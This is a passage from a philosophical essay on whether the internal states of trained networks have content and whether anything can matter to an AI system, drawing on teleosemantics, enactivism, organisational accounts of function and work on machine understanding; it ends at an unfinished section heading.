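A state can also have content when the output means nothing. For example, a network rewarded only for helping a second system estimate radar images might learn to send "zub" whenever there is a thunderstorm. The state that produces "zub" plausibly represents thunderstorms, or at least their radar echoes, although "zub" is not a word in any human language. The state's content doesn't depend on whether the two systems' signals count as a small language.

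The two views differ if the network sends "scattered showers" for thunderstorms instead. On the community view, the phrase means scattered showers, so the output is false whenever there is a thunderstorm, even if it serves the second system well. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an output gets its meaning from the states that produce it, and that users can misinterpret a system by taking its words to mean something else. On their view, the network's phrase would mean thunderstorms, and a person who left home with only a light coat would have misunderstood it.

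The community view seems more natural for a chatbot that answers in English, because people rely on its words in their ordinary sense. If it says "Warsaw" while an internal state correctly tracks the move to Kraków, the answer is still false. So neither a true nor a false answer shows whether the model has an internal state that represents the facts.

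## What makes things matter to an organism

On a teleosemantic theory, a frog's snap at a lead pellet is a mistake because of what helped the frog's ancestors, not because this frog goes hungry. Other philosophers and biologists start from the living animal and ask how anything can be good or bad for it. Most of them answer that things matter to an animal because it must keep acting to stay alive.

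### The tick and its Umwelt

Jakob von Uexküll's *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934) describes how a female tick, after mating, climbs to the tip of a twig and waits for a mammal. She has no eyes and, on his account, no hearing or sense of taste. The skin of every mammal gives off butyric acid, and the smell makes her let go. If she lands on something warm, she finds a hairless spot, bores in and fills herself with blood. If she lands on something cold, she has missed and must climb back up. Experiments with artificial membranes showed that a tick will drink any liquid of the right temperature. Later research found, however, that ticks also respond to the carbon dioxide animals breathe out, and that they usually grab a passing animal rather than drop on it.

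Von Uexküll used *Umwelt*, an ordinary German word for environment, to mean the world made up of what an animal can perceive and do. He asked readers to picture a soap bubble around each creature in a meadow, containing only that creature's world. In a newer translation of the same book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, he compares the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. Raisins stand out to the gourmet, and butyric acid to the tick, because they have a special biological significance for them. He says he isn't asking how butyric acid smells to the tick.

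He described each step of the tick's behaviour as a functional cycle, in which a cue triggers an action and the action leads to a new cue that replaces the first. The smell makes the tick drop. When she lands, the feel of hair replaces the smell and sets her running about. The warmth of bare skin then makes her stop running and bore in.

Von Uexküll knew that a physiologist could call the tick's behavior a chain of three reflexes. He replied that living cells, unlike machine parts, perceive stimuli. A bell's clapper, he said, works only if something swings it, whereas a muscle contracts in response to any outside influence that affects it. This argument is weak because a mousetrap also snaps shut whether a mouse, a pencil or a gust of wind sets it off. He also asked a better question, which was why only three of the many effects a mammal has on its surroundings matter to the tick. A Darwinian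 would answer that ticks with these responses left more offspring. Von Uexküll rejected Darwinian biology, so he needed an answer that came from the tick itself.

### Metabolism and need

The philosopher Hans Jonas looked to metabolism to explain why things matter to an organism. *Hans Jonas' Philosophy of the Organism* quotes a letter he wrote to his wife as a soldier, in which he calls freedom a "foundational character of life as such". He meant a kind of freedom that even a bacterium has. Unlike a stone, an organism remains the same thing while replacing its matter. It is free in that it doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but it always needs to take in new ones.

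An organism builds itself out of its food and dies if it stops doing so for too long. A dried tardigrade, a tiny animal that can shut down nearly all its metabolism, can stop for years and still revive. A car also takes in fuel, but the fuel never becomes part of the engine, and the car remains intact when the engine is off.

EBSCO's *Mortality and Morality by Hans Jonas*, a summary of a collection of his essays, reports that Jonas described an organism's continued striving to preserve itself as "self-concern", and that he was sensitive to the charge of anthropomorphism. The charge has some force, because the chemical fact that a bacterium would fall apart without its own activity doesn't obviously imply that it is concerned about anything.

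In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the same dependence without mentioning concern. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes whose products regenerate the network and form the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, enzymes help make the membrane's molecules, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to react. In 1974 Maturana, Varela and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of such a system. A catalyst on a grid turned particles of raw material into links, which joined into a closed chain around the catalyst. Raw material could pass through the chain, but the catalyst couldn't. When a link decayed, a newly made one could fill the gap.

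Maturana and Varela at first held that purposes belong only to an observer's description of a living system. Varela later changed his mind, arguing in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber that self-production, or autopoiesis, gives an organism purposes of its own. This became a central idea of enactivism, which treats cognition as something living bodies do in dealing with their surroundings. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) trace the enactive idea of autonomy to autopoiesis, but they warn that later work has extended the original theory and perhaps departed from it. One addition is an emphasis on precariousness, which means that a system ceases to exist unless it keeps acting to maintain itself.

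### How sucrose becomes food

In *Life and mind* (2004), a tribute to Varela, Thompson explains the idea with a bacterium in water where sugar is more concentrated in one direction. Receptors in the bacterium's membrane bind sugar molecules. While the concentration rises, the bacterium swims forward by rotating its flagella, the long filaments on its surface. Otherwise it tumbles until it happens to face a better direction.

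Sucrose is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it, since nothing in the molecule's structure alone makes it food. The common laboratory bacterium *E. coli* K-12, for example, can't grow on sucrose, so sucrose isn't food for that strain. Varela and Thompson call it sense-making when an organism's activity gives its surroundings this kind of significance. Sucrose matters to a bacterium that feeds on it, by the bacterium's own standards, because the bacterium's continued existence depends on it.

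Sucrose is food for an organism that can metabolize it, whether or not an observer interprets it that way. But it would be food even for a bacterium that could neither detect it nor move towards it, so something can be good for an organism without the organism treating it as good. Sense-making is supposed to include treating things as good, but a metabolism that can use sucrose only makes sucrose good for the organism.

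### Better and worse

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, objects that autopoiesis can't explain why some conditions are better than others, because a system either produces itself or doesn't. Suppose a cell dies if its energy store falls below 10 units. One cell has 80 units, and another has 12 and is losing one every minute. Both are producing themselves, so by the standard of autopoiesis they are doing equally well until the second cell dies a little over two minutes later.

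A cell may also survive a disturbance without registering it, because it had energy to spare. Di Paolo calls this robustness and thinks sense-making needs something more, which he calls adaptivity. An adaptive system can regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings. When it gets close enough to the limits of what it can survive, it distinguishes changes that lead towards those limits from those that lead away, and acts to turn the first kind into the second. If the cell with 12 units responds to its falling energy store by searching for sugar, then losing energy is worse for it than gaining energy, and the difference shows in what the cell does.

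This repairs the theory, but the bacterium is no longer such an easy example of it. *E. coli* usually finds sugar by comparing how much its receptors are binding now with how much they were binding a few seconds ago. The comparison concerns molecules outside the cell, and its result would be the same whether the cell's energy store were full or nearly empty. Swimming up the sugar gradient does help the bacterium stay alive, but only because its receptors happen to respond to things it can digest, and natural selection is the obvious explanation for that match. *E. coli* also has a receptor whose activity follows changes in the cell's own energy metabolism. Responding through this receptor fits Di Paolo's definition much better, because the cell is responding to its own condition.

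### Functions without selection

A theory of this kind also needs an account of functions that doesn't rely on ancestors. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) object that selected functions are "epiphenomenal", meaning that attributing one to a part gives no information about what the part contributes to the organism now.

Mossio and colleagues give a candle flame as one example of a system that maintains itself. Its heat vaporises wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen. The flame helps to maintain the conditions it depends on, and they call this circular dependence organisational closure. They claim that closure explains two puzzling features of functions. The first is that we can say a process exists because of what it does, since it would stop without its effects. The second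 is that there is a way the system "must" behave, since otherwise it would cease to exist.

A flame's components still have no functions, because they all contribute to the flame in the same way. An organism makes distinct parts that contribute differently. On the organisational account, a trait has a function in a system if and only if:

1. the trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation;
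2. that organisation produces and maintains the trait;
3. the system produces several distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets these conditions because it pumps the blood that keeps the body alive, and the body keeps the heart alive. Oxygen is useful to the body but has no function in it, because the body doesn't make oxygen. A part is dysfunctional when it meets the second and third conditions but fails the first. Eyes have a function even though blind people can live without sight, because sighted people stay alive in a way that depends on their eyes.

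The thumping of the heart is the standard example of an effect that isn't a function. But Mossio and colleagues allow that it could have a secondary function, because a doctor who hears it may make a diagnosis that helps keep the patient, and so the heart, alive.

The step from closure to norms is the weakest part of the account. A flame must stay hot to go on burning, but that is only a necessary condition, and nobody thinks a flame that goes out has done anything wrong. Mossio and colleagues deny that the flame's components have functions, but they don't clearly deny that the flame has norms, because they derive norms from closure and the flame has closure. Anyone who doubts that oxygen matters to a flame needs some further feature of organisms to explain why sugar matters to a bacterium. Di Paolo's adaptivity is a reasonable candidate, since a flame doesn't change what it does when its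 wax is about to run out.

### The saccharin gradient

Mark Bickhard, from whom Mossio and colleagues take the flame example, explains error by contrasting a candle flame with a bacterium. The flame maintains itself in only one way. The bacterium can switch between swimming and tumbling as conditions change, so it helps maintain its ability to maintain itself. Swimming forward helps only in some surroundings. Bickhard says that a bacterium that swims implicitly presupposes that it is in such surroundings, and this presupposition can be false.

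Suppose the bacterium's receptors also respond to saccharin, a sweetener that gives it no energy. It will swim up a gradient of saccharin as it does a gradient of sugar, and the presupposition will be false. Bickhard explains the error by saying that this kind of swimming helps the bacterium stay alive under the right conditions, which don't hold here. His explanation doesn't involve the bacterium's ancestors or an observer. Saccharin may not be the best example, but in 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some sugars that it can hardly metabolise.

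The presupposition is about what swimming will achieve, not about sucrose molecules. The bacterium also cannot discover its mistake. Bickhard thinks a full theory of representation must explain how a system can detect its own errors, and he looks for this ability in more complex animals. A frog that flicks its tongue at a pebble, for example, gets feedback when no food arrives.

The saccharin case becomes harder if the gradient happens to lead the bacterium to real sugar that it wouldn't otherwise have reached. Swimming towards saccharin has then kept it alive. Mossio and colleagues hold that how often something contributes to self-maintenance doesn't affect whether it counts as a contribution, so they seem unable to dismiss this contribution as a fluke. If error is a failure to contribute, the bacterium made no error. Bickhard could reply that the presupposition was about the saccharin itself,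 which gave no energy, and that the bacterium only found sugar later, by luck. But then something other than the effect on survival has to determine what the presupposition was about. A defender of selected functions can say that the response spread because it led earlier bacteria to things they could digest, so swimming towards saccharin was a mistake that happened to turn out well.

### Where history and organisation disagree

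For most traits, selected and organisational functions coincide. The heart's pumping, for example, helped ancestral animals and helps living ones. The two theories give different results when a trait helped an organism's ancestors but doesn't help the organism now, or the reverse.

Suppose chance produces an exact copy of a bacterium, as it produced Swampman. On a theory of selected functions, the copy's receptors have no function and so can't misrepresent anything. On the organisational account, they have functions once the copy's metabolism is maintaining them. Read strictly, this account requires a short delay, because the accident produced the copy's first parts and the copy has yet to produce its own. The organisational account gives the more plausible answer to whether sugar matters to the copy, since the copy will starve without it just as the original would. It is less obvious that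 needing sugar gives the copy states that are about sugar.

The theories also disagree about traits that once helped an organism and now harm it. For example, some marine bacteria have magnets that guide them away from oxygen by pointing them towards magnetic north, which is downwards only in the northern hemisphere. If someone moves these bacteria to the southern hemisphere, the same magnets lead them up into water that kills them. On a theory of selected functions, the magnets still have their old function but fail to perform it. Mossio and colleagues instead say that traits which no longer do what selection favoured *had* a function.

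That seems to leave the magnets with no function to fail at. Mossio and colleagues can still call the magnets dysfunctional, because they judge a trait by how systems of its class maintain themselves, and bacteria of this class do so with working magnets. But they also say that the definition of a class depends on context. If the class is "bacteria of this kind in northern waters", the magnets are failing. If it is "bacteria of this kind in southern waters", they never had a function there. A history of selection gives a firmer answer. The organisational account, however, directly explains why the oxygen is bad for these bacteria, whatever the magnets are for.

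Reproduction is the most awkward case for organisational theories, and von Uexküll's tick is an example. The smell of butyric acid, the most significant thing in her Umwelt, leads her to her last meal of blood, after which she drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies. Von Uexküll mentions ticks in Rostock that survived without food for eighteen years, so hunger was not an urgent threat. If things matter to an organism only because they help it continue to exist, it is hard to say why the smell matters to her.

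Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, so defining function by selection easily accounts for the tick. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive traits have no function for the individual, but suggest that they have functions in a larger self-maintaining system, such as a series of generations. Craig Delancey proposed instead that there are two kinds of function, one for traits that sustain an individual and another for traits that reproduce themselves in a new one. In *Biological organization and cross-generation functions* (2011), Saborido, Mossio and Moreno reply that the larger systems maintain themselves in the same sense as individual organisms do, so a single definition is enough. They also criticise theories that define a trait's function by how the trait reproduces itself, because a growing cancer might then count as having a function.

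A single definition may be simpler, but if the self-maintaining system is the lineage of ticks, then the blood meal is good for the lineage rather than for the female, who is a part of it that gets used up. This is a reasonable theory of what her mouthparts are for, but it gives up the claim that made the approach attractive, that things matter to the tick by her own standards.

### From mattering to content

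Cojocariu bases grounding on encounters that matter to an organism, such as a cat's encounter with a mouse. The accounts of life partly explain why the mouse matters to the cat, but they don't yet explain how a state of the cat could be about the mouse.

A bacterium that responds to sucrose need not represent it. A sunflower shoot bends towards light, which it needs, and botanists can explain the bending by the movement of a growth hormone without mentioning representation. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that simple organisms are directed at things in their surroundings without having any states that are true or false. Many enactivists welcome this conclusion, since they developed sense-making as an alternative to explaining behaviour by internal representations. The objection is therefore more serious for Bickhard, who wants to explain representation, than for Thompson.

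Bickhard's bacterium has something that resembles representation. Its receptors carry information about sugar, its flagella respond to the receptors, and it can mistake saccharin for sugar, so it roughly meets Harding's three conditions. If an edge detector in the visual cortex has content, it would be strange to deny it to the bacterium only because the bacterium is small.

But what the state is about is still as unclear as it was for the frog. The bacterium's state could mean "sucrose", "food", "energy that way" or "something that binds this receptor". On the last reading, a bacterium that swims towards saccharin gains nothing, but its state isn't false. Self-maintenance favours "food" or "energy", because those keep the bacterium going. This is close to Millikan's answer for the frog, and it has the same awkward result that an organism can represent something it can't detect.

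Survival also seems too coarse a standard for most human thoughts. Someone in Lisbon who believes that Kraków is the capital of Poland will probably live as long as a neighbour who believes it is Warsaw, although the two beliefs differ in content and the first is false. A false belief may even help, as when a patient who overestimates the chance of recovery keeps to a difficult treatment and survives as a result.

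Enactivists can answer that people maintain more than their metabolism. Varela had already generalised autopoiesis to a broader notion of autonomy, under which the nervous system, for example, could count as maintaining its own organisation. Habits, friendships and ways of speaking might then set standards too. Calling Kraków the capital of Poland could be a mistake by the standards of a conversation even if it threatens nobody's life. This makes the theory much more flexible but weakens its connection with need, since a person can drop a habit and still be well.

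It also doesn't guarantee that the new standards have anything to do with truth. A rumour that Poland has moved its capital keeps itself going if everyone who hears it passes it on, and it may do this better than a dull correction would. If the standard is whether the rumour keeps circulating, nothing has gone wrong. Calling it false requires a different standard, which depends on where the capital is.

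## Whether a trained system has norms of its own

A frog that keeps snapping at pellets goes hungry, whereas a language model that names the wrong capital goes on running exactly as before. Several philosophers and biologists conclude from differences of this kind that nothing can mean anything to a trained network. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A thing has significance for a system only if the system has standards of its own, by which the thing is good or bad for it.
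2. Only a precarious, self-maintaining system has such standards.
3. Trained networks do not maintain themselves in this way.
4. So nothing has significance for a trained network.

The opening premise is close to a definition, so the dispute is mainly about precariousness and whether AI systems lack it. People also often take a further, unstated step from "nothing matters to the network" to "its internal states aren't about anything".

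In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues from biology that an algorithm cannot want or need anything. An organism's main goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal, whereas an algorithm's goals come from the people who program it. An organism must also keep rebuilding itself, while an algorithm does no work to persist and can be "stored, erased, and reloaded indefinitely" without working any worse.

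Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, test language models against three conditions for being an agent. An agent must sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, its norms must arise from that process, and it must be the source of its own behaviour. Under the third condition, a patient whom a nurse moves in bed isn't acting, even if the move does the patient good. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT does not sustain itself and has no norms of its own. They think it is partly the source of its behaviour, since it writes only when prompted but its own output then helps to determine what it writes next.

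Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann make a related argument about language in *Large Models of What?* (2024). They treat language as something people do together, and argue that language models lack three of its features: embodiment, participation and precariousness. A chatbot has nothing to lose by apologising badly, for example, whereas a person might lose a friend.

### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He was writing about programs that followed explicit logical rules. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes, retells one of his examples. A woman's pet rat runs up the leg of her jeans. She "very sheepishly" lowers them to get it out, and passers-by applaud. German has several words for "sheepish", which variously suggest that someone is simple, stupid or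 bashful. Haugeland thought that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident was, and that this requires a sense of self that events can compromise.

This no longer holds up as a claim about performance. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) accepts that today's language models meet the kind of challenge Haugeland set, but argues that his criticism applies to them all the more. On Lemelin's reading, giving a damn means caring, in a sense taken from Martin Heidegger, and being able to take responsibility. Engineers couldn't add it to a system and leave the rest unchanged, because it would change the nature of all the system's other abilities.

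Jaeger also predicted limits on performance, writing that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity and that a purely syntactic system has no room for double meanings. Barandiaran and Almendros agree with him that language models aren't agents, but note that these models can explain jokes. The argument from missing stakes therefore has to rest on how the systems are organised, since we can no longer use it to predict which tasks they will fail.

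*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) also draws on Heidegger to argue that a system without care cannot question its own objective or ask whether optimising is appropriate at all. It offers this as an interpretation of machine learning and doesn't claim that a network's operations are the same as human ways of existing.

A frog cannot question its goals or take responsibility either, yet flies matter to it. Heidegger and Haugeland require far more than a need for food, so a bacterium that meets Jonas's standard fails theirs. Someone who cites all three against AI has to choose which standard to apply. If significance requires responsibility, then nothing is significant to most animals either, and if it requires only need, the story about the rat is irrelevant.

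### Standards that come from outside

Evolution also shaped organisms by a standard that they don't hold. Natural selection favoured frogs that left descendants, but a frog has hunger, not the aim of having descendants. So a system shaped by an outside standard may still have standards of its own.

The fact that people designed a system does not show that it lacks norms of its own. Suppose chemists built a bacterium from scratch to clean up oil spills, and it had to digest oil to survive. Oil would matter to it just as sugar matters to a natural bacterium, even though people had chosen its diet. Jaeger could agree, because this bacterium would make its own parts, and he expects that any artificial general intelligence would come out of a biology laboratory. But then his argument depends on how a system is organised now, and his point that people impose an algorithm's goals adds little.

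Barandiaran and Almendros object that the loss function is "completely extrinsic" to a model's operations. When a deployed model runs, nothing calculates a loss. A defender of trained networks can reply that ancestral selection is also absent when a frog snaps at a fly today. This is a good defense of the claim that networks have selected functions, because such functions depend on the past in both cases. It is a much weaker argument that anything matters to the network, because a frog that keeps missing flies goes hungry and weakens, and nothing in the network corresponds to that hunger.

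Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that ChatGPT can often find its mistakes when someone asks, but doesn't notice them otherwise. This evidence has weakened, since newer models trained to reason step by step often check and correct their work before they answer. But a model that corrects itself may still be no worse off for being wrong.

### Caring about more than survival

A hunger striker puts a cause above food. Jaeger mentions such exceptions to the rule that organisms try to stay alive. He explains most self-sacrifice by its benefits to offspring, relatives or other members of the species, and says that suicide takes considerable effort because it goes against a survival instinct. This might explain how evolution could produce creatures that sacrifice themselves, but it doesn't explain why the cause matters to the striker, who may have no relatives among the people it would help.

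Less dramatic cases are common. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) discusses an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump. When the experimenters asked for a pencil, most children took an easy one. Children who had been told to play often went for the high ones. Their survival didn't depend on getting any pencil, but while they were playing, reaching a high one counted as a success.

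Barandiaran and Almendros allow for this, because they think norms can come from habits as well as metabolism. On their view, a person's identity is partly a network of habits that support one another, and acting on those habits maintains it. Their example is a philosopher struggling to write a good paper about GPT.

This fits people better but makes machines harder to exclude. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to talk like a gruff sea captain. Each reply becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next one, so gruff replies make further gruff replies more likely. The captain's manner sustains itself for as long as the conversation lasts, but few people would conclude that a polite reply is bad for the captain.

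Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that human habits change the brain and body that produce them, whereas a conversation doesn't change the model's weights. But the conversation does change the transcript, which the model processes again at every step. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves compare GPT to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

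A better answer might be that habits set standards only for something already alive. That would exclude the captain and keep the hunger striker. But it makes life a precondition for caring about things rather than the source of everything people care about, and it needs a separate argument that only life could be that precondition.

Other writers look for the source of norms in society. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on Robert Brandom, who held that people have commitments because they keep track of what others have said and hold one another to it. On this view, a language model's outputs enter the practice when people assess them, but the model doesn't assess anyone. Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that training on human feedback brings models into some practices governed by norms. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that people use models within such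 practices without the models taking part. On its account, a model doesn't treat a reward as a reason it could accept or reject, and it bears no responsibility for what it writes.

A chatbot can point out that a user has contradicted herself, which looks a lot like keeping track of her commitments. It is harder to see how anyone could hold the chatbot to its own commitments. A person who lies may lose other people's trust for years, whereas a rebuke to a chatbot may be lost when the conversation ends. Developers could change some of this by giving the chatbot a lasting memory and a reputation to lose. The social account also can't replace the biological one, because flies matter to frogs even though frogs make no commitments.

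### What would have to maintain itself

A file of weights doesn't maintain itself, but neither does DNA in a freezer, and the file may be the wrong thing to examine. Shanahan (2024) points out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that a language model on its own "doesn't do anything until it is embedded in a larger system". Barandiaran and Almendros find it difficult to say what the system is in GPT's case. It could be the text being processed, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

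An agent with a memory and tools is a better candidate for having norms of its own. Suppose such an agent has to earn money online to rent the computer it runs on, and nobody will restart it if its account runs out. It then has to keep acting to continue existing. It could also monitor its balance and look for work as the balance falls, which resembles the adaptivity that Di Paolo requires.

The agent doesn't make its own parts, so anyone who thinks significance requires self-production will say that nothing matters to it. The case is harder for those who emphasise precariousness and adaptivity. They could point out that the program would run just as well with one cent left as with plenty of money, whereas a starving cell gets worse at everything it does, including looking for food, because it lacks the energy that drives its activity. The agent needs money because of an arrangement with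 a landlord, who could cancel the rent without changing anything in the agent.

Jaeger points out that algorithms can be stored and reloaded. A backup makes destruction less harmful to a system, but it doesn't show that nothing can be good or bad for that system. A dried tardigrade can also stop for years and start again, and if doctors could restore a person from a complete record, her hunger today would presumably still matter to her.

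### Machines that regulate themselves

A thermostat set to 20 degrees acts against changes in temperature, and we can say it has failed if the room gets cold. But the cold doesn't harm the thermostat, and the standard of 20 degrees belongs to whoever set the dial.

Reinforcement learning can make an agent's reward depend on its own condition. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed rewarding an agent for moving its internal state closer to a set point. In a simple version with one energy level, *e*, and a set point of 50, the reward for each step is

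*r* = |50 − *e*(before)| − |50 − *e*(after)|

A meal that adds 10 units of energy earns the agent 10 points if its energy is 30, because the meal brings it 10 units closer to the set point. If its energy is already 50, the same meal lowers its score by 10 points. Whether food is good or bad for the agent's score therefore depends on the agent's state, just as whether food is good or bad for an animal depends on the animal's state.

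But the energy level is only a number in the program. If it reaches zero, the simulation ends and the programmer starts another. The agent may "starve" thousands of times during training, and the network that controls it can improve as a result. A programmer could also reverse the sign of the reward so that training favoured starvation, and the network's calculations would run just as well. Nobody could do this to a cell, because a cell's energy powers the processes that regulate it.

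A programmer could make the simulation more like a cell by switching off parts of the network as energy falls. Failure would then damage the agent's ability to prevent further failure. Jaeger accepts that computers can simulate self-producing systems, but argues that these simulations will always be incomplete and that software depends on hardware it did not make. Incompleteness seems the weaker objection, because a simulation could leave out much of what a cell does and still include its needs. Whether a simulated need is a real need matters more. A simulated calculator really does add, but a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. A simulated need may be real if needing is a matter of how processes depend on one another, but not if it requires physical parts that decay unless something rebuilds them.

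Di Paolo had taken a different approach in a 2000 study, using artificial evolution to produce simulated robots that steered towards lights. Selection also favoured robots whose artificial neurons kept their activity within certain limits. Whenever a neuron's activity left those limits, a rule altered its connections. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors. At first the robots turned away from the lights. After a long period, some began to approach them again, even though they had not evolved with swapped sensors.

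These robots regulate something inside themselves, and they change their own organisation to do so. But approaching a light isn't good for them in any further sense. It coincides with stable neurons only because evolution selected for both. If a robot kept its neurons stable while driving away from the light, no rule would correct it. A robot also doesn't cease to exist when its neurons leave their limits.

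Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers should build machines with vulnerable bodies. Such a robot would be made of soft materials full of sensors that register strain and damage, and it would have to keep its own condition within survivable limits. They suggested that this could give a machine something like feelings, which it would use to evaluate what happens to it. Torn skin would be a real change in the robot, unlike a low number in a simulation, and might leave it less able to avoid further tears. This proposal comes closest to the conditions that Barandiaran and Almendros set, but the robot would still rely on people to make its parts unless it could also repair and replace them. The proposal also concerns the whole body, so attaching a fixed language model to such a robot wouldn't give the model needs unless damage to the body affected how the model worked.

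### Goals an agent chooses

Gershman asks where objectives come from in the first place. In standard reinforcement learning, a designer chooses the reward. Gershman wants agents to choose their own goals by a rule that depends on their own state, which he calls a subjective function. His main example uses expected prediction error, the amount by which the agent can expect results to exceed its predictions:

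*U*(*g*) = *V*(*g*) − *V̂*(*g*)

Here *V*(*g*) is the reward that the agent can expect if it pursues goal *g*, and *V̂*(*g*) is its current estimate of that reward. If the exit of a maze has a value of 0.8 and the agent's estimate is 0.3, pursuing the exit scores 0.5. Once the agent has learned the correct value, the score drops to zero and the agent moves on, whereas an ordinary agent would keep returning to the exit. A goal that the agent knows is impossible also scores zero. Two agents in the same maze may choose different goals because they have learned different things.

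These goals depend on the agent, but Gershman chose the rule for selecting them, partly because it leads to a wide range of goals. An agent that chose its own rule would need another rule to make that choice. People didn't choose to be curious either. If having standards of one's own required choosing every rule behind them, nobody would have any.

Gershman also considers what would stop an agent that sets its own rewards from finding everything infinitely rewarding. He suggests that in nature, creatures that enjoyed falling off cliffs would not survive for long. His artificial agent isn't constrained in this way, so the formula has to provide the constraint. If the agent made everything rewarding, nothing would exceed its predictions, and its score would fall to zero. So precariousness might matter even if it doesn't create norms, because it limits which norms can last.

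Gershman also observes that although hunger seems internal to an agent, a programmer can treat it as part of the environment by moving the boundary between agent and environment, without changing the agent's behaviour. So we can't use the mathematics of reward to determine whether a standard belongs to the agent. A cell makes and repairs its own boundary, so at least that boundary isn't a modeller's choice.

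| System | Regulates its own condition | Ceases to exist if it fails | Makes its own parts | Chooses among goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, only the room's | No | No | No |
| Agent rewarded for its energy level | Yes, in simulation | Only in simulation | No | No |
| Di Paolo's robots | Yes, their neurons' activity | No | No, but they change their connections | No |
| Man and Damasio's proposed machine | Yes | Possibly | Only if it can rebuild itself | Not necessarily |
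| Gershman's agent | Not necessarily | No | No | Yes, by a rule that people chose |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Jaeger says that all organisms, even bacteria, set their own goals. That is true in the sense that a bacterium's needs come from its own organisation, but a bacterium doesn't choose between goals as Gershman's agent does. Progress towards AI systems that set their own objectives may therefore not weaken the argument from missing stakes, because an agent could keep choosing new goals without being any better or worse off for reaching them.

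### Content that matters to someone else

Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows only that nothing matters to a trained network. An insulin pump could be controlled by a network that learned to estimate blood sugar by being corrected whenever a blood test disagreed. If one of the network's states indicates high blood sugar when the wearer's is low, then on a teleosemantic theory that state misrepresents the wearer's blood sugar, and so has content. That content matters to the wearer, whom the error could kill, even though it makes no difference to the pump.

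Jaeger combines the two conclusions. He argues that the correlations in an algorithm can't be true representations because they have no meaning beyond the algorithm's own data and code, but his main argument concerns needs and goals. To reach a conclusion about content, he would have to show that training and feedback can't connect a state to anything outside the program, which doesn't follow from the pump's lack of needs.

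Barandiaran and Almendros more carefully say that language models have derived intentionality, which, like derived meaning, comes from the people who wrote the training text. When a model reasons in writing, its own purposeful-looking sentences shape what it writes next, which they count as a further level of derivation. They deny that the model has purposes of its own, without claiming that its sentences are about nothing. Their three conditions for agency don't address whether its internal states also have content that doesn't depend on interpreters.

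Concern may also exist without content. Cojocariu, following Hutto and Myin, holds that a cat's encounter with a mouse involves concern but no content. If he is right, things can matter to an animal whose states aren't true or false. He adds that content appears only when language becomes coordinated with such encounters. This claim about how content arises doesn't follow from a model's lack of concerns.

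An enactivist might argue that content depends on stakes because only stakes can make something an error. Without them, the pump's state would just be a signal that occurs in certain conditions. On the teleosemantic view, the corrections made during training set the standard for error. A critic of this view has to show that history can't set standards for content, and that argument would apply to the frog's evolutionary history as much as to the pump's training.

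Even if a system has no concerns of its own, it still matters in practice whose concerns it serves. Topos Institute (2025) presents Haugeland's remark alongside the computer scientist Terry Winograd's proposal to work out what it would mean to build and deploy systems that support human concern and care. A pump could provide that support without caring about anything, as long as its states track the wearer's blood and not just whatever usually satisfied its trainers.

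## Grounding and understanding

A network that controls an insulin pump can have a state about the wearer's blood sugar, but few people would say that the pump understands diabetes. People do say that language models understand diabetes, and they might mean several things. A model has inferential understanding if it uses words correctly in reasoning, such as by inferring "her blood sugar will rise" from "she missed her insulin". It has referential understanding if its words also connect with insulin and blood, and not only with one another. Explanatory understanding means grasping why insulin lowers blood sugar. Conscious understanding means grasping it with the kind of experience a student has when a diagram suddenly makes sense. A doctor has all four, so ordinary speech rarely separates them, but a machine might have some without the others.

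### Abilities and internal models

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues review how philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists use the word "understanding". They ask anyone who claims that a system understands something to specify which system they mean and what it understands. The system might be a trained model alone, a model with a search tool, or a model together with the person guiding it. A model might understand English grammar but not the patient it is talking to.

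Understanding consists in what a system can do, according to ability-based accounts, or in what it has inside, such as a representation of how the parts of something depend on one another, according to model-based accounts. Chen and colleagues compare these accounts using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores measurements for a fixed list of times. EQUATION calculates the distance as *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. Because the formula ignores air resistance, EQUATION gets only 76% of the answers right on one test, while LOOK-UP gets 83%.

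If understanding is just the test score, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better than EQUATION. But if LOOK-UP's list contains only whole seconds, it has no answer for 1.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 11 metres. An ability-based account can therefore favour EQUATION by counting performance on new cases. A model-based account favours EQUATION because only EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance.

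Either kind of account can add a requirement about the system's history, such as contact with the thing it understands, or about its conscious experience. These choices determine what a test result shows. A high score on a law exam might be part of what legal understanding is, or only evidence for it. The evidence is usually good for human candidates, because people who can pass can generally handle cases the exam leaves out, but this needs to be checked for a language model.

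### Whether grounding is enough

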